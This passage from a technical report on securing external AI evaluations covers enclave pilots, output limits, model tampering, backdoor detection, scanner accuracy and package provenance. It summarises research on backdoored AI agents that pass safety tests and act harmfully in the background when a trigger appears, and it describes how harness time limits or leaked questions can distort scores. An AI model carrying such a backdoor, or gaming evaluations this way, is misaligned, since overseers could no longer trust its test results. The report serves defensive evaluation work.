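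4. The developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only this enclave can read them.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. The enclave runs the test only after both approve, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

A hash is useful only if people know what software it stands for. Ideally, the source code is public and always builds into the same file, so anyone can rebuild it and compare the hashes. But the lowest layers of the chip's software are secret, so users have to trust the manufacturer for those.

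The code review in the last step may also reveal how the developer's model works and how the evaluator's test works. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out the sensitive parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

### What the pilots measured

Four projects have tried using enclaves for AI evaluations. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the earliest, a 2024 pilot by OpenMined with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cambridge team's prototype that also publishes proof of the results. Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tested tools for inspecting a model's internals. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma,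 2026) reports the results of that test for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclaves. *Double Blind Evals* describes the most recent pilot, which Google DeepMind ran.

| Project | Model | Machine | Secret weights? | Main measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2, a small model from 2019 | Nvidia H100 processor, Microsoft's cloud | No | 28 minutes to agree on and run a test |
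| Cambridge, 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed | Four ordinary processor cores, Amazon's cloud | No | 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on a graphics processor (GPU) without an enclave |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1, with about 744 billion weights | Eight Nvidia H200 processors | No | Inspection took 33% longer inside the enclave |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Nvidia H100 processor, Google's cloud | Yes | No scores or speeds published |

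The 2024 pilot used only five rows of test data. Moving the data and running the model took 1 minute and 11 seconds. People spent the other 27 minutes or so agreeing on what to run, even though they were already on the same call. *Double Blind Evals* likewise identifies legal agreements and code review, rather than computing, as the main bottleneck. This suggests that standard contracts and pre-approved code would save more time than faster chips.

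The Cambridge prototype was still very slow because Amazon's enclaves could not use a GPU. One such machine would take 63 days to process ten million tokens, a plausible size for a large evaluation, while the GPU used for comparison would take about 14 hours. Schnabl and colleagues price the prototype at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU at $0.12, a ratio of about 48. Their summary gives the ratio as 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without an enclave.

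Most of the delay came from using an ordinary processor. Running the model inside the enclave was only about 10% slower than running it on the same number of cores without one, although the enclave needed a larger machine, which roughly doubled the cost. The team also had to compress the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The compressed model answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version, though the two setups also differed in how much text the model could take in. Results from auditing the compressed model might therefore not hold for the full one.

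*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) said in January that such methods needed large efficiency gains before they could work for frontier models. Pour Demain's test, published that June, answers much of this concern. It covered a model almost a hundred times larger than the Cambridge one, and normal use of the model was only about 7% slower inside the enclave. Inspecting its internals was 33% slower. (McCann-Sayles and Verma give a range of 33–38% for GLM-5.1, but their table suggests that the higher figure belongs to another model.)

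The extra delay arose because the inspection tool needs the GPU to stop at each step, and the encrypted connection between the processors makes each stop take longer. But inspection slows a run even without an enclave. In the test that Tinfoil reports in most detail, a run took 0.445 seconds normally, 1.567 seconds with the inspection tool, and 2.168 seconds with the tool in an enclave. An auditor who can accept the delay from inspecting a large model's internals can therefore probably accept the enclave's delay too. Tinfoil sells enclave services, but it published timings that others could try to reproduce.

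### How much the Gemini pilot protected

The Google DeepMind pilot is the only one of the four in which both sides had real secrets. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it in August. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested the model with questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark maintained by the industry group MLCommons. No model had been given these questions before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content.

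According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind did not see the questions or answers, and the evaluators did not see the weights. The evaluators can therefore reuse the questions, which they could not safely do after sending them through an ordinary API.

*Double Blind Evals* acknowledges three gaps in this protection. Google's code for running the model included proprietary parts that the evaluators could not inspect or check against an approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not build an identical copy of the enclave's operating system, because the build uses Google's private signing keys. And Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

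Google therefore owned the model, operated the machines and was part of the system used to verify them. The arrangement protects well against questions accidentally leaking into Google's training data, which is probably the most common danger, but less well against a developer determined to cheat, because the evaluators had to trust Google at several points where the ideal design wouldn't require it.

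The weights never left Google's cloud, so the pilot provides little evidence about whether a developer could safely send them to a machine run by someone else. The evaluators also only sent questions and received answers, without examining the model's internals. Nobody has yet publicly combined the three things that a deep independent audit needs: secret frontier weights, access to internals, and a machine that the developer does not run. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* judges that the enclaves are ready for this, but that the software that would let auditors measure internals without revealing the weights still has to be built and tested.

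### How enclaves fail

An attestation shows which software is running, but that software may still be unsafe. The security company Trail of Bits audited the enclave system that WhatsApp uses to process private messages with AI and found 28 problems, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers get round the privacy protections (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). One lesson was not to trust data that the attestation does not cover. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, has far more engineers than any AI evaluator, so a small team should not expect to build a safe enclave system on its first attempt.

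The hardware can fail too. Both *Double Blind Evals* and *Attestable Audits* rely on encrypted memory to protect secrets from someone who physically examines the machine. In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that weaken this protection. With physical access to a server and equipment costing about $1,000 or less, they obtained protected data or keys from Intel or AMD enclaves. TEE.fail also undermined attestations for Nvidia's processors. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to withstand such physical attacks.

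These attacks change whom the two sides have to trust, although they do not help a hacker who can reach the server only over the internet. Trask and colleagues say that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to conspire to break an enclave's guarantees. After the 2025 attacks, a cloud company, or one of its technicians, might be able to break them alone. If the developer runs the machine, the evaluator's questions are at risk. If a neutral company runs it, the weights are at risk as well, so the developer should inspect the building and its guards as carefully as the software.

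Someone who stole the attestation signing keys could make an ordinary computer look like a genuine enclave. The developer can reduce this risk by sending weights only to particular machines in a data centre it has checked, instead of to any machine with a valid attestation.

Running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers makes the result more believable, because anyone faking it would have to break all of them. But Schnabl and colleagues point out that it also makes the secrets less safe, because a thief has to break only one. A developer worried about losing its weights should therefore choose one well-guarded system, even though a regulator might prefer several.

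RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported enclaves as the next step in protecting weights, but noted in 2024 that the technology was not ready for production. Development has continued since then. The security company Irregular has published design principles with Anthropic, and the UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a joint research programme between its AI and cybersecurity agencies.

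### Proving a result with mathematics

A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It then runs the model on the auditor's question and produces a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer came from the committed weights and reveals nothing else about them. The auditor can check the proof on their own computer, and the check would fail if the developer had substituted a better-behaved model.

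The obstacle is speed. Schnabl and colleagues describe such proofs as orders of magnitude slower than their enclave approach. Even a hundredfold slowdown would stretch the 14-hour GPU test to 57 days. For now, the method suits small models, or a few answers that the two sides dispute.

With a proof of this kind, the developer also sees the auditor's questions, because it has to run the model on them. Other techniques can run the model on encrypted questions, but they add more computation. And a proof about one set of weights doesn't establish what customers receive unless somebody checks that the public service uses the same weights.

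Proofs and enclaves work best when people can specify the computation exactly. Many audit questions are vaguer, such as whether a company's internal documents support its safety claims. *Auditor in a box* discusses replacing the human go-between with an AI model that both sides trust, running in a sealed environment that they also trust. The model could read both sides' secrets and report only its conclusion. This would allow more flexible audits, but one side might manipulate the model, and neither could easily check its judgement.

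### Limiting how much data can leave

All these methods send something back to the auditor, and a thief could try to send the weights out the same way. RAND's SL4 therefore includes a hardware limit on how fast data can leave the system that holds the weights. This works because the weights are much larger than the text the model produces.

Suppose that a model's weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and that the machine can send out at most 1 GB a day. The whole file would need

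1,000 GB ÷ 1 GB per day = 1,000 days,

or about two years and nine months. A token of English text averages roughly four characters, or four bytes, so ten million tokens of transcripts take up about 40 megabytes (MB). The auditor could receive all of them in one day and use only 4% of the limit. During a four-week evaluation, a thief who used the whole allowance every day would get 28 GB, or 2.8% of the weights.

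The calculation assumes that the limit covers every way out, including logs, backups, maintenance connections and disks that someone could carry away. It also assumes that the thief needs the complete, uncompressed file. If a copy a quarter of the size were good enough, the thief could extract it in 250 days. The Mistral leak involved a compressed copy, and the Cambridge team's model still worked after a similar reduction, though less accurately.

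Small models need tighter limits on outgoing data. The 8-billion-weight Llama model takes up about 16 GB uncompressed, so an attacker could copy it out in 16 days at 1 GB a day. Since the transcripts take up only 40 MB, the developer could set the limit at 100 MB a day. Copying would then take 160 days for the small model and about 27 years for the terabyte one.

Raw data about a model's internals is too large to export under such a limit. If each layer of a model produces 4,096 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations from a single layer over ten million tokens come to 82 GB. At 1 GB a day, exporting them would take 82 days. The auditor should analyse them next to the weights and export only the conclusions, such as how accurately a classifier could detect deception. The limit then hinders the audit little, but the auditor has to get the analysis right without a copy of the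 raw data on its own systems.

Some of RAND's experts thought limits on output were extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Which view is right may depend on what the machine is used for. A public service that writes 250 billion tokens a day sends out about a terabyte of text, so a cap on total volume could not block theft without also blocking normal use. A machine reserved for one audit has little legitimate output, so a strict cap would barely interfere with the work.

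Someone who controlled the machine could still try to hide pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. The developer can check for this by rerunning a sample of the requests on a separate, trusted machine and comparing the answers. The comparison has to allow some variation, because identical requests can produce slightly different answers even when no one has tampered with them, but it still leaves much less room for hidden data. To keep the auditor's questions private, the second machine would also need to be an enclave.

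Limiting the volume of outgoing data can't protect short secrets, such as a description of the model's architecture or a new training technique, because they would use a tiny fraction of the 40 MB that the auditor legitimately needs. To protect these, the developer has to decide before the audit what the auditor needs to see, and have a person read everything that is sent out.

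## Tampering with models, test tools and results

Limits on outgoing data help keep model weights secret, but they do not prevent tampering. If someone alters a model after its evaluation, the results no longer describe it. Altering the tests or scores can make a dangerous model look safe.

An intruder could tamper with the model file, the serving system, the evaluation harness or the reported result. The model file holds the weights, and the serving system runs the model and adds the system prompt and filters. The table describes a typical evaluation, though arrangements vary.

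| Target | Who can normally change it | What a change would do |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | A few of the developer's staff and their release tools; evaluators only if they fine-tune | Alter the model's behaviour for everyone who later uses that file |
| Serving system | The developer's engineers, and sometimes a cloud company | Alter the answers without changing the weights, for example by switching off a filter or substituting another model |
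| Evaluation harness | The evaluator's staff, and people who write the software it depends on | Alter the tasks or the scoring, so that every run gives a wrong result |
| Reported result | The evaluator's staff, and the developer if it edits or approves the draft | Mislead everyone who relies on the report, even if the tests were sound |

An evaluator who only sends queries can't change the model file or the serving system, but controls most of the test harness and the report. An attacker who breaks into such an evaluator's systems is therefore much more likely to cause a false report than to damage the model.

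### Write access and disposable copies

In their matrix, Hurel and colleagues rate write access to a model's internals "high" more often than any other type of access, mainly because a change to the weights persists after the session ends, unlike a jailbreak. Fine-tuning a model for an experiment can also weaken its safeguards by accident.

Despite these ratings, the same paper's table of controls has no row for model manipulation. The closest control is "sandboxed fine-tuning", which Hurel and colleagues list under jailbreaks. Sandboxed fine-tuning deserves more prominence because it removes most of the danger to the deployed model.

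The developer copies the weights to separate storage, lets the evaluator fine-tune the copy, and deletes it when the evaluation ends. The account used for fine-tuning has no write access to the original. Changes to the copy will not affect customers unless somebody releases it by mistake. Many fine-tuning methods don't need a full copy, because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file. Several evaluators can then share one read-only original, each with a separate add-on.

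The copy still needs protection because it may be more dangerous than the original. An evaluator may fine-tune a model to find out what it can do without its safeguards, and the resulting model would be useful to a thief. Hurel and colleagues' example of manipulation is WormGPT, a chatbot for criminals whose maker claimed to have fine-tuned the open model GPT-J on data about malware. This did not change anyone else's copy of GPT-J, so the case is better evidence of the harm an altered copy can do than of tampering with a deployed model. They cite no case in which anyone tampered with a deployed model through an evaluator.

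### Changed models that pass ordinary tests

Retesting an altered model might not reveal the change. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained models to be helpful during evaluation and harmful in other circumstances. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) notes that such models pass standard safety evaluations. If a trigger appears in one ordinary request in a million, an evaluator who sends 10,000 such requests has about a 1% chance of including it.

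Even an evaluator whose tests happen to include the trigger may not notice the tampering. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an altered AI agent that gives users the same answer with or without the trigger, but also takes a harmful action in the background when the trigger is present. A test harness that scores only the final answer would give this agent the same score as the unaltered one, so the harness should also record every tool the agent uses.

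Researchers planted these backdoors themselves, so the experiments don't measure how often attackers do so. Researchers have also made some progress on detection. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. No prior knowledge of the trigger is needed to use it.

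Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the model in Pour Demain's enclave test. The scanner may also miss triggers that depend on context.

Other detectors have similar limits. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reports 92.5% accuracy with no false alarms and calls its system ready for production, but leaves testing on a range of models and backdoors to future work. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method that suggests possible triggers. On an open reconstruction of Hubinger's setup, the method found phrases close to the real trigger, which would give an investigator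 a useful lead, but none of them set off the hidden behaviour.

Detectors that read a model's internal activations have done better in controlled tests. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites one that ranked cases of imminent misbehaviour above normal ones more than 99% of the time. An evaluator who can only query the model cannot use such a detector, which is another argument for deeper access.

A developer can check its own model much more easily by comparing file hashes. If it recorded the file's hash before giving anyone write access, it can compute the hash again and see whether even one weight has changed. Backdoor detectors are more useful for models from elsewhere, or when someone may have tampered with the model before the developer recorded the hash. A developer that finds a change should restore a clean copy, because ordinary safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor.

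### A conversion service and a code reviewer

Services that help people make their models or code safer can also be used to tamper with them. Researchers have demonstrated this in two well-known cases. In both, the service ran other people's files while holding powerful credentials.

Many models use Pickle, a file format that can contain instructions as well as data, so opening a malicious file can run an attacker's code. Hugging Face developed a safer format, safetensors, which stores only the weights, and set up a service to convert older models to it. After each conversion, an official bot proposed adding the new file to the model's page, and the owner could accept or refuse.

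Hugging Face's service for converting models to the Safetensors format had to open each file before converting it. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that a malicious model could exploit this to run code inside the service. An attacker could then have stolen the credential of the service's bot and proposed changes to any model on the site in the bot's name. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI models, also argued that an attacker could have altered other people's models as the service converted them. It built its own imitation of the service to test whether such a change would last.

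The bot had made more than 42,000 contributions, and Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. A model's owner would have had little reason to doubt a security improvement from an official account, and could not have spotted altered weights by reading the file. HiddenLayer did not take the bot's credential and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the weakness. It warned Hugging Face before publishing so the company could shut down or secure the service, but its post does not describe any fix.

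Hugging Face could have known about the danger sooner. Almost a year earlier, Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), a review of the safetensors library, had listed the project's conversion tool as vulnerable to malicious code. The online service used the project's conversion code.

The second case involved CodeRabbit, a service that uses AI to review proposed changes to software. It needs to read a project's code and post comments, but its users had also given it permission to change the code. *How We Exploited CodeRabbit* (Amiet, 2025) describes how researchers at Kudelski Security submitted a change that made one of CodeRabbit's checking tools run their own code on its servers. They found keys to AI companies' models there, as well as the private key that CodeRabbit used to identify itself to GitHub.

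Amiet says this gave the researchers read and write access to a million repositories, including private ones. The figure comes from CodeRabbit's website and probably includes projects on sites other than GitHub, so the GitHub key alone may have given access to fewer. The researchers tried the key on only a few accounts, to confirm that it worked.

Kudelski Security reported the flaw to CodeRabbit on January 24, 2025. According to CodeRabbit's *Our response to the January 2025 Kudelski Security vulnerability disclosure* (2025), the company switched off the tool within an hour, replaced the affected credentials within three hours, and moved the tool into an isolated environment within twelve. All its other tools already ran in isolation. CodeRabbit found no sign that anyone else had used the flaw.

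Neither demonstration was a real-world attack or involved an AI evaluator. But an evaluator that let a service like CodeRabbit change its harness would be trusting that service with its results. If the service is only meant to comment on code, it should only have permission to read code and write comments, and a person should make any changes it suggests.

### How often model-file scanners are wrong

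Evaluators that download open models and developers that accept fine-tuned files from outsiders often scan the files before opening them. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared four such scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which runs each model in isolation and monitors what it does. The first column of results covers malicious models they found on Hugging Face in spring 2026, and the other two cover an older collection of test files.

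| Scanner | Malicious models found on Hugging Face (of 41) | Malicious test files found (of 84) | Safe test files wrongly flagged (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12 | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | 23 | 79 | 16 |
| Fickling | 33 | 2 | 252 |
| ModelAudit | 38 | 82 | 91 |
| ModelShield | 41 | 47 | 0 |

ModelShield's perfect score in the first column means little, because Ali and Case used ModelShield to find those 41 models. ModelShield missed almost half of the malicious test files, mostly because they did nothing harmful when it ran them. The other results depend heavily on the sample. Fickling found 80% of the malicious models in one collection but 2% in the other, where it could not read many of the files. A scanner's accuracy figure is therefore of little use unless the buyer knows which kinds of file the figure covers.

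False alarms are a bigger problem in practice than the table suggests, because malicious models are rare. Ali and Case ran the four older scanners on 10,000 models from their scan. At least one scanner flagged 565 of them, and manual checks confirmed only eight as malicious. The other 557 were about 5.6% of the safe models but almost 99% of the alarms. Even a scanner that caught all eight and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe models would raise about 100 false alarms, and people who see that many soon stop reading them.

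*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 25% of 706 safe files. That is four times the rate in Ali and Case's test, but Hugging Face had no scan result for 685 of the files, so those may have been unusually hard to scan. It had labelled the other 21 "unsafe", though all were harmless. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that uses a language model to judge how each suspicious instruction is used. It caught every malicious file in their own benchmark and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the safe ones, but it may perform worse on other files.

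### When a "clean" label makes things worse

A malicious file that a scanner misses does the most harm when people rely on the scanner and become less careful. Suppose an evaluator opens every downloaded model on an isolated machine that holds no keys, so a malicious file has little to steal. The evaluator then buys a scanner that catches 93% of malicious files and starts opening the files that pass on its main system, which holds its keys to unreleased models. The 7% that the scanner misses can now steal those keys, so the evaluator was safer without the scanner. The scanner would have helped if the evaluator had kept using the isolated machine.

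For *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) uploaded malicious test files to Hugging Face with the site's permission. Two were in a format that none of the site's scanners supported, and Hugging Face labelled both "Safe". The researchers also surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading one from a site that scans its files. The survey was small and recruited partly through social media, but the answers are consistent with the worry that scanning can give users false reassurance. A scanner that can't read a file should report the file as unchecked.

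Choosing a format that can't carry code removes much of the need to scan for it. The move away from Pickle, which can carry code, is well advanced. Qin and colleagues found Pickle files in only 9.3% of about 10,000 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Those repositories still contained 9,544 Pickle-based files, some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM.

The safest formats hold only weights, so the user has to get the code that runs the model from somewhere else and trust it. Other formats describe the whole model in what looks like plain data, and the program that opens the file turns the description back into working code. Digregorio and colleagues found six flaws in two such systems, Keras and Skops, that could let a malicious file run an attacker's code. The maintainers have since released fixes. No format protects against altered weights. A valid safetensors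 file can contain a model with a backdoor, and a scanner that looks for malicious code will miss it because the backdoor is in the weights.

### Leaked answers, altered scores and the wrong version

An evaluation can also give a false result without anyone tampering with the model, if the test questions or answers have leaked into its training data. This could happen if the evaluator published them or the developer kept a record of earlier tests. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in general, and an evaluator tests it with 200 of them. If 100 of those were in its training data with the correct refusals, the model might refuse all 100 and 80 of the other 100, for a score of 90%. Its failure rate would then appear to be 10% instead of 20%.

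Leaks distort a test of dangerous abilities in the opposite direction. A model that has memorised the answers to questions about viruses looks more capable than it is, which could lead to needless restrictions. The developer could also use the leak as an excuse to dismiss a score that was mostly right. To check for leaks, the evaluator can withhold some questions from all developers and compare the model's scores on the old questions and the withheld ones. In the example above, a difference between 100% on the old questions and 80% on the withheld ones is unlikely to be due to chance.

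A very small change to the test harness can affect which safeguards a model is released with. Suppose an agent can complete 20 of 50 hacking tasks (40%), and the developer has promised stricter safeguards for any model that completes 30%. Someone shortens the time limit in the harness, and the agent runs out of time on ten of those 20 tasks. Its score falls to 20%, and the developer releases it without the extra safeguards. An attacker or a colleague trying to save money could make this change. Evaluators can catch many such errors by including a few tasks with known solutions and checking that the harness accepts those solutions within the time limit.

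Even when test results are sound, the model tested may differ from the one released. Developers often keep training a model after outsiders have tested an early checkpoint, and they may change the system prompt or filters shortly before release. These changes are usually innocent, and some fix problems that the evaluators found. The evaluation report should identify the exact weights, system prompt, filters and harness version used, so that readers can tell whether the results apply to the released product. The developer should tell the evaluator about any later change, so that they can decide together which tests to repeat.

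### Protecting the tests and the scores

Everyone, including automated tools, should have read-only access by default, because most evaluators never need to change a model and most of their staff never need to change the scoring code. Raw transcripts should go into storage that lets people add records but not edit them, or delete them before the agreed date. If a score later looks odd, the evaluator can then check what the model wrote.

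A second person should have to approve the few changes that matter most, such as edits to the scoring code or corrections to final scores. An intruder would then need to take over two accounts, and the second person could catch honest mistakes. The system should enforce this rule, including for automated accounts. Requiring approval for every script would slow a small team badly and encourage people to approve changes without reading them.

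Independent reruns can catch problems that approval misses, but different kinds of rerun find different problems. Scoring the stored transcripts again with a clean copy of the scoring code takes few resources, needs no access to the model, and reveals altered scoring. But detecting leaked answers requires new questions, and detecting a changed model requires new runs. Whoever repeats the work should use a different harness if possible, since two evaluators using the same faulty harness will get the same wrong answer.

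Rerunning a small number of tasks detects only large changes in a model's success rate. A model that completes 40% of tasks on average will usually complete between 30 and 50 in a run of 100. Repeating 100 tasks after release would therefore probably reveal that the success rate had halved, but not that it had changed by five percentage points.

If the developer runs the serving system for both tests, it could also use the same unrepresentative model in both. The evaluator can make this harder by buying an ordinary customer account and sending some of the questions through it without telling the developer. It should choose questions it can safely reveal, and allow for filters that may apply only to customers.

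## Proving where software and models came from

Comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed, but a person who downloads the file first has to know which hash is the right one. If the download page lists the hash, an attacker who replaces the file can replace the hash too. A provenance attestation is a signed statement that links a file's hash to the source code and the build that produced it. (The enclave attestations discussed earlier describe the software running on a machine, whereas these describe how somebody made a file.)

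### Six steps from source code to a checked download

When a third-party evaluator releases a new version of its harness, a developer may want to check the package before running it near an unreleased model.

1. The evaluator's programmers choose a commit, whose hash identifies the exact source code.
2. A build service such as GitHub's fetches that commit and turns it into a package, following the project's workflow.
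3. The service computes the package's hash.
4. The service signs a statement that links this hash to the repository, the commit and the workflow.
5. A public log records the signature and the time.
6. The developer hashes the package it downloaded, checks the signature and the log entry, and compares the repository and workflow with the ones it expected.

The final comparison is easy to skip, but the other steps give little protection without it. Anyone with a GitHub account can get a valid signature for a package built from their own repository, so a program that checks only whether the signature is valid would accept an attacker's package.

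Many package sites rely on Sigstore, a free signing service. Programmers used to sign with private keys that they kept for years, but PyPI (2024) found that neither its staff nor its users could verify many of the old signatures on its site. With Sigstore, the build service gives each job a short-lived token that identifies the workflow. Sigstore exchanges the token for a certificate that expires within minutes, and the job uses the certificate to sign. This leaves no long-lived signing key to steal, although hostile code inside the job may be able to use the token.

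The log lets people notice misuse of the signing system. It combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one final hash depends on every entry. Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 hashes, because 2³⁰ is about a billion. Anyone who kept an earlier final hash can also check that the operator has not rewritten old entries. An attacker who signs in a project's name therefore leaves a permanent record, but someone has to monitor the log to notice it.

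Package registries also differ in what they record. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports that npm stores one statement about how a package was built and another about its publication. PyPI's usual attestation covers only the upload and names the workflow that sent the file. Users of most Python harnesses can therefore learn which workflow published a package, but they don't get a full description of how it was built.

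### What the SLSA levels promise

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification that grades this kind of evidence. The current version is 1.2, announced in November 2025 (SLSA, 2025). It has a Build track, which covers how source code becomes a package, and a new Source track, which covers how people change the code. The table summarises SLSA's *Build* and *Source*.

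| Level | What it requires | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | A record of the build, which may be unsigned | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit; anyone can forge the record |
| Build L2 | A hosted service runs the build and signs the record | Changes after the build; unsophisticated attackers, and staff who fear dismissal or prosecution |
| Build L3 | The service also stops builds from affecting one another and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Changes during the build by insiders, other customers of the service, or people with stolen credentials |
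| Source L1 | A version control system | Confusion about which version is which |
| Source L2 | A permanent history, with evidence of who changed what and when | Unrecorded or rewritten changes |
| Source L3 | Automatic enforcement of the project's own rules, with evidence that they were in force | Changes that bypass those rules |
| Source L4 | Agreement by two trusted people to every change | One dishonest insider or one stolen account |

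Level 0 in either track means no guarantee. The two tracks are independent, so a project could reach Build L3 while one person controls its source code. Its build service would then package whatever that person wrote, including malicious code.

SLSA does not assess code quality or protect users from a dishonest producer. A package's SLSA level also does not cover its dependencies, which matters for harnesses because they have so many. Draft tracks for dependencies and for the machines that run builds would fill some of these gaps, but the requirements for build machines may change significantly, according to SLSA.

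A project with one maintainer cannot meet Source L4, because it requires a second person to review changes. Many small evaluation tools probably have only one maintainer. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* (2024) raised the same concern about two-person review. A small evaluator could ask someone at another organisation to approve changes to its scoring code, though that person would need time to read them properly.

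### How many packages have attestations

The share of packages with attestations depends heavily on what researchers count. PyPI (2025) counted uploads in its review of the year. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest versions of packages on four sites. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, sampled 815 packages on five sites. Each package had published at least four releases since April 2024.

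| Study | What it counted | Share with provenance |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI | More than 3.9 million files uploaded in 2025 | 17% |
| Solarin and colleagues | Latest versions on npm, PyPI, RubyGems and Crates.io | 2.0–6.6%, depending on the site |
| Santos-Grueiro | Regularly updated packages with provenance on any release | 43% on npm, 40% on PyPI |

These figures are compatible. Many packages have had no new release since attestations became available, which lowers the share in Solarin's count. Active projects are more likely to publish through an automated pipeline that creates attestations by default, and PyPI's figure counts each of their releases separately.

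An evaluator's harness probably uses mostly active packages, so the 40% figure may be the most relevant one. Even at that rate, a harness that installs 200 packages would have about 120 with no provenance, and an attacker could target any of them.

### How many users check them

Nobody has published how many people verify attestations. The closest evidence is in *Package managers have an integrity problem* (Ryan, 2026), which tested 25 package managers, the programs that download and install packages. Ryan simulated an attacker-controlled package site that added malicious code to legitimate packages, and recorded which package managers installed the altered packages.

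Only one of the 25, the program for the Go language, verified signatures by default. Six others could if the user configured them. Nine, including pip, Poetry and uv, which most Python programmers use, lacked working verification code. The other nine had no signatures to verify.

Lock files worked much better. If a project had one, Poetry and uv detected the altered package without further setup, and pip did so after extra steps. For now, an evaluator that writes its harness in Python therefore gets more protection from a lock file than from attestations. A lock file cannot help if the package was already malicious when somebody recorded its hash.

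PyPI verifies each attestation when it receives a file and refuses the upload if the check fails. This keeps out broken signatures, but users who rely on PyPI's check give up the main advantage of a signature, which is not having to trust PyPI.

Both producers and users find the tools hard to work with. *Analyzing Challenges in Deployment of the SLSA Framework* drew on 1,523 GitHub issues about SLSA, and Nesbitt reports that the main obstacles were complicated implementation and unclear communication. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), an interview study of Sigstore users, found that they valued its public log and compatibility with other tools but still had trouble using it.

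Automatic rules also raise false alarms. Since November 2025, pnpm, a package manager for JavaScript, has offered a setting that refuses any release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. The setting is meant to stop thieves who publish with a stolen password, since they usually can't produce the project's normal provenance. Santos-Grueiro tried it on 1,000 popular packages and found that 16 would not install. A single security fix that a maintainer had published by hand caused 14 of those failures. Many users responded by exempting that fix from the rule.

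The setting would also have missed most attacks, because only 17.5% of the attacked npm packages in Santos-Grueiro's census had earlier evidence to compare with. The study also reconstructed 41 malicious releases from 12 past incidents, of which pnpm's rule would flag 17. The attackers could have got 15 of those 17 past the rule by adding evidence that their access already let them create. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 without relying on signatures.

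### Malicious packages with valid attestations

An attacker who takes over a project's pipeline can get genuine attestations for malicious packages. This happened in December 2024 to Ultralytics, a Python package for computer vision. As Nesbitt recounts, the first malicious releases came from the project's own workflow and had valid attestations, while a later batch, which the attacker published with a stolen token, had none. This difference helped investigators tell how each release was published. In *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*, Martin-Jones credits the attestations with making it possible to audit the attack.

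A larger case followed on May 11, 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. The attack spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the name of the AI developer Mistral. SLSA (2026) explains that a badly configured workflow let outsiders run code in TanStack's pipeline. That code altered stored files that the release job later reused, and the attackers then took the job's identity token. The malicious packages' attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch.

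Several reports said that these packages had reached SLSA Build L3. The SLSA project replies that npm's provenance reaches only L2, and that a service meeting L3 would have kept one job from altering files that another job used. The project has an interest in defending its own standard, but the L3 requirements do forbid such tampering. The project also concedes that the misconfigured workflow was outside the standard's scope, and that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted build can still produce correct provenance.

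A simpler check would have caught the attack sooner. Both jobs that published malicious packages failed because one of the project's own tests had found a problem. An alert for any job that fails but still publishes something would have gone off within minutes.

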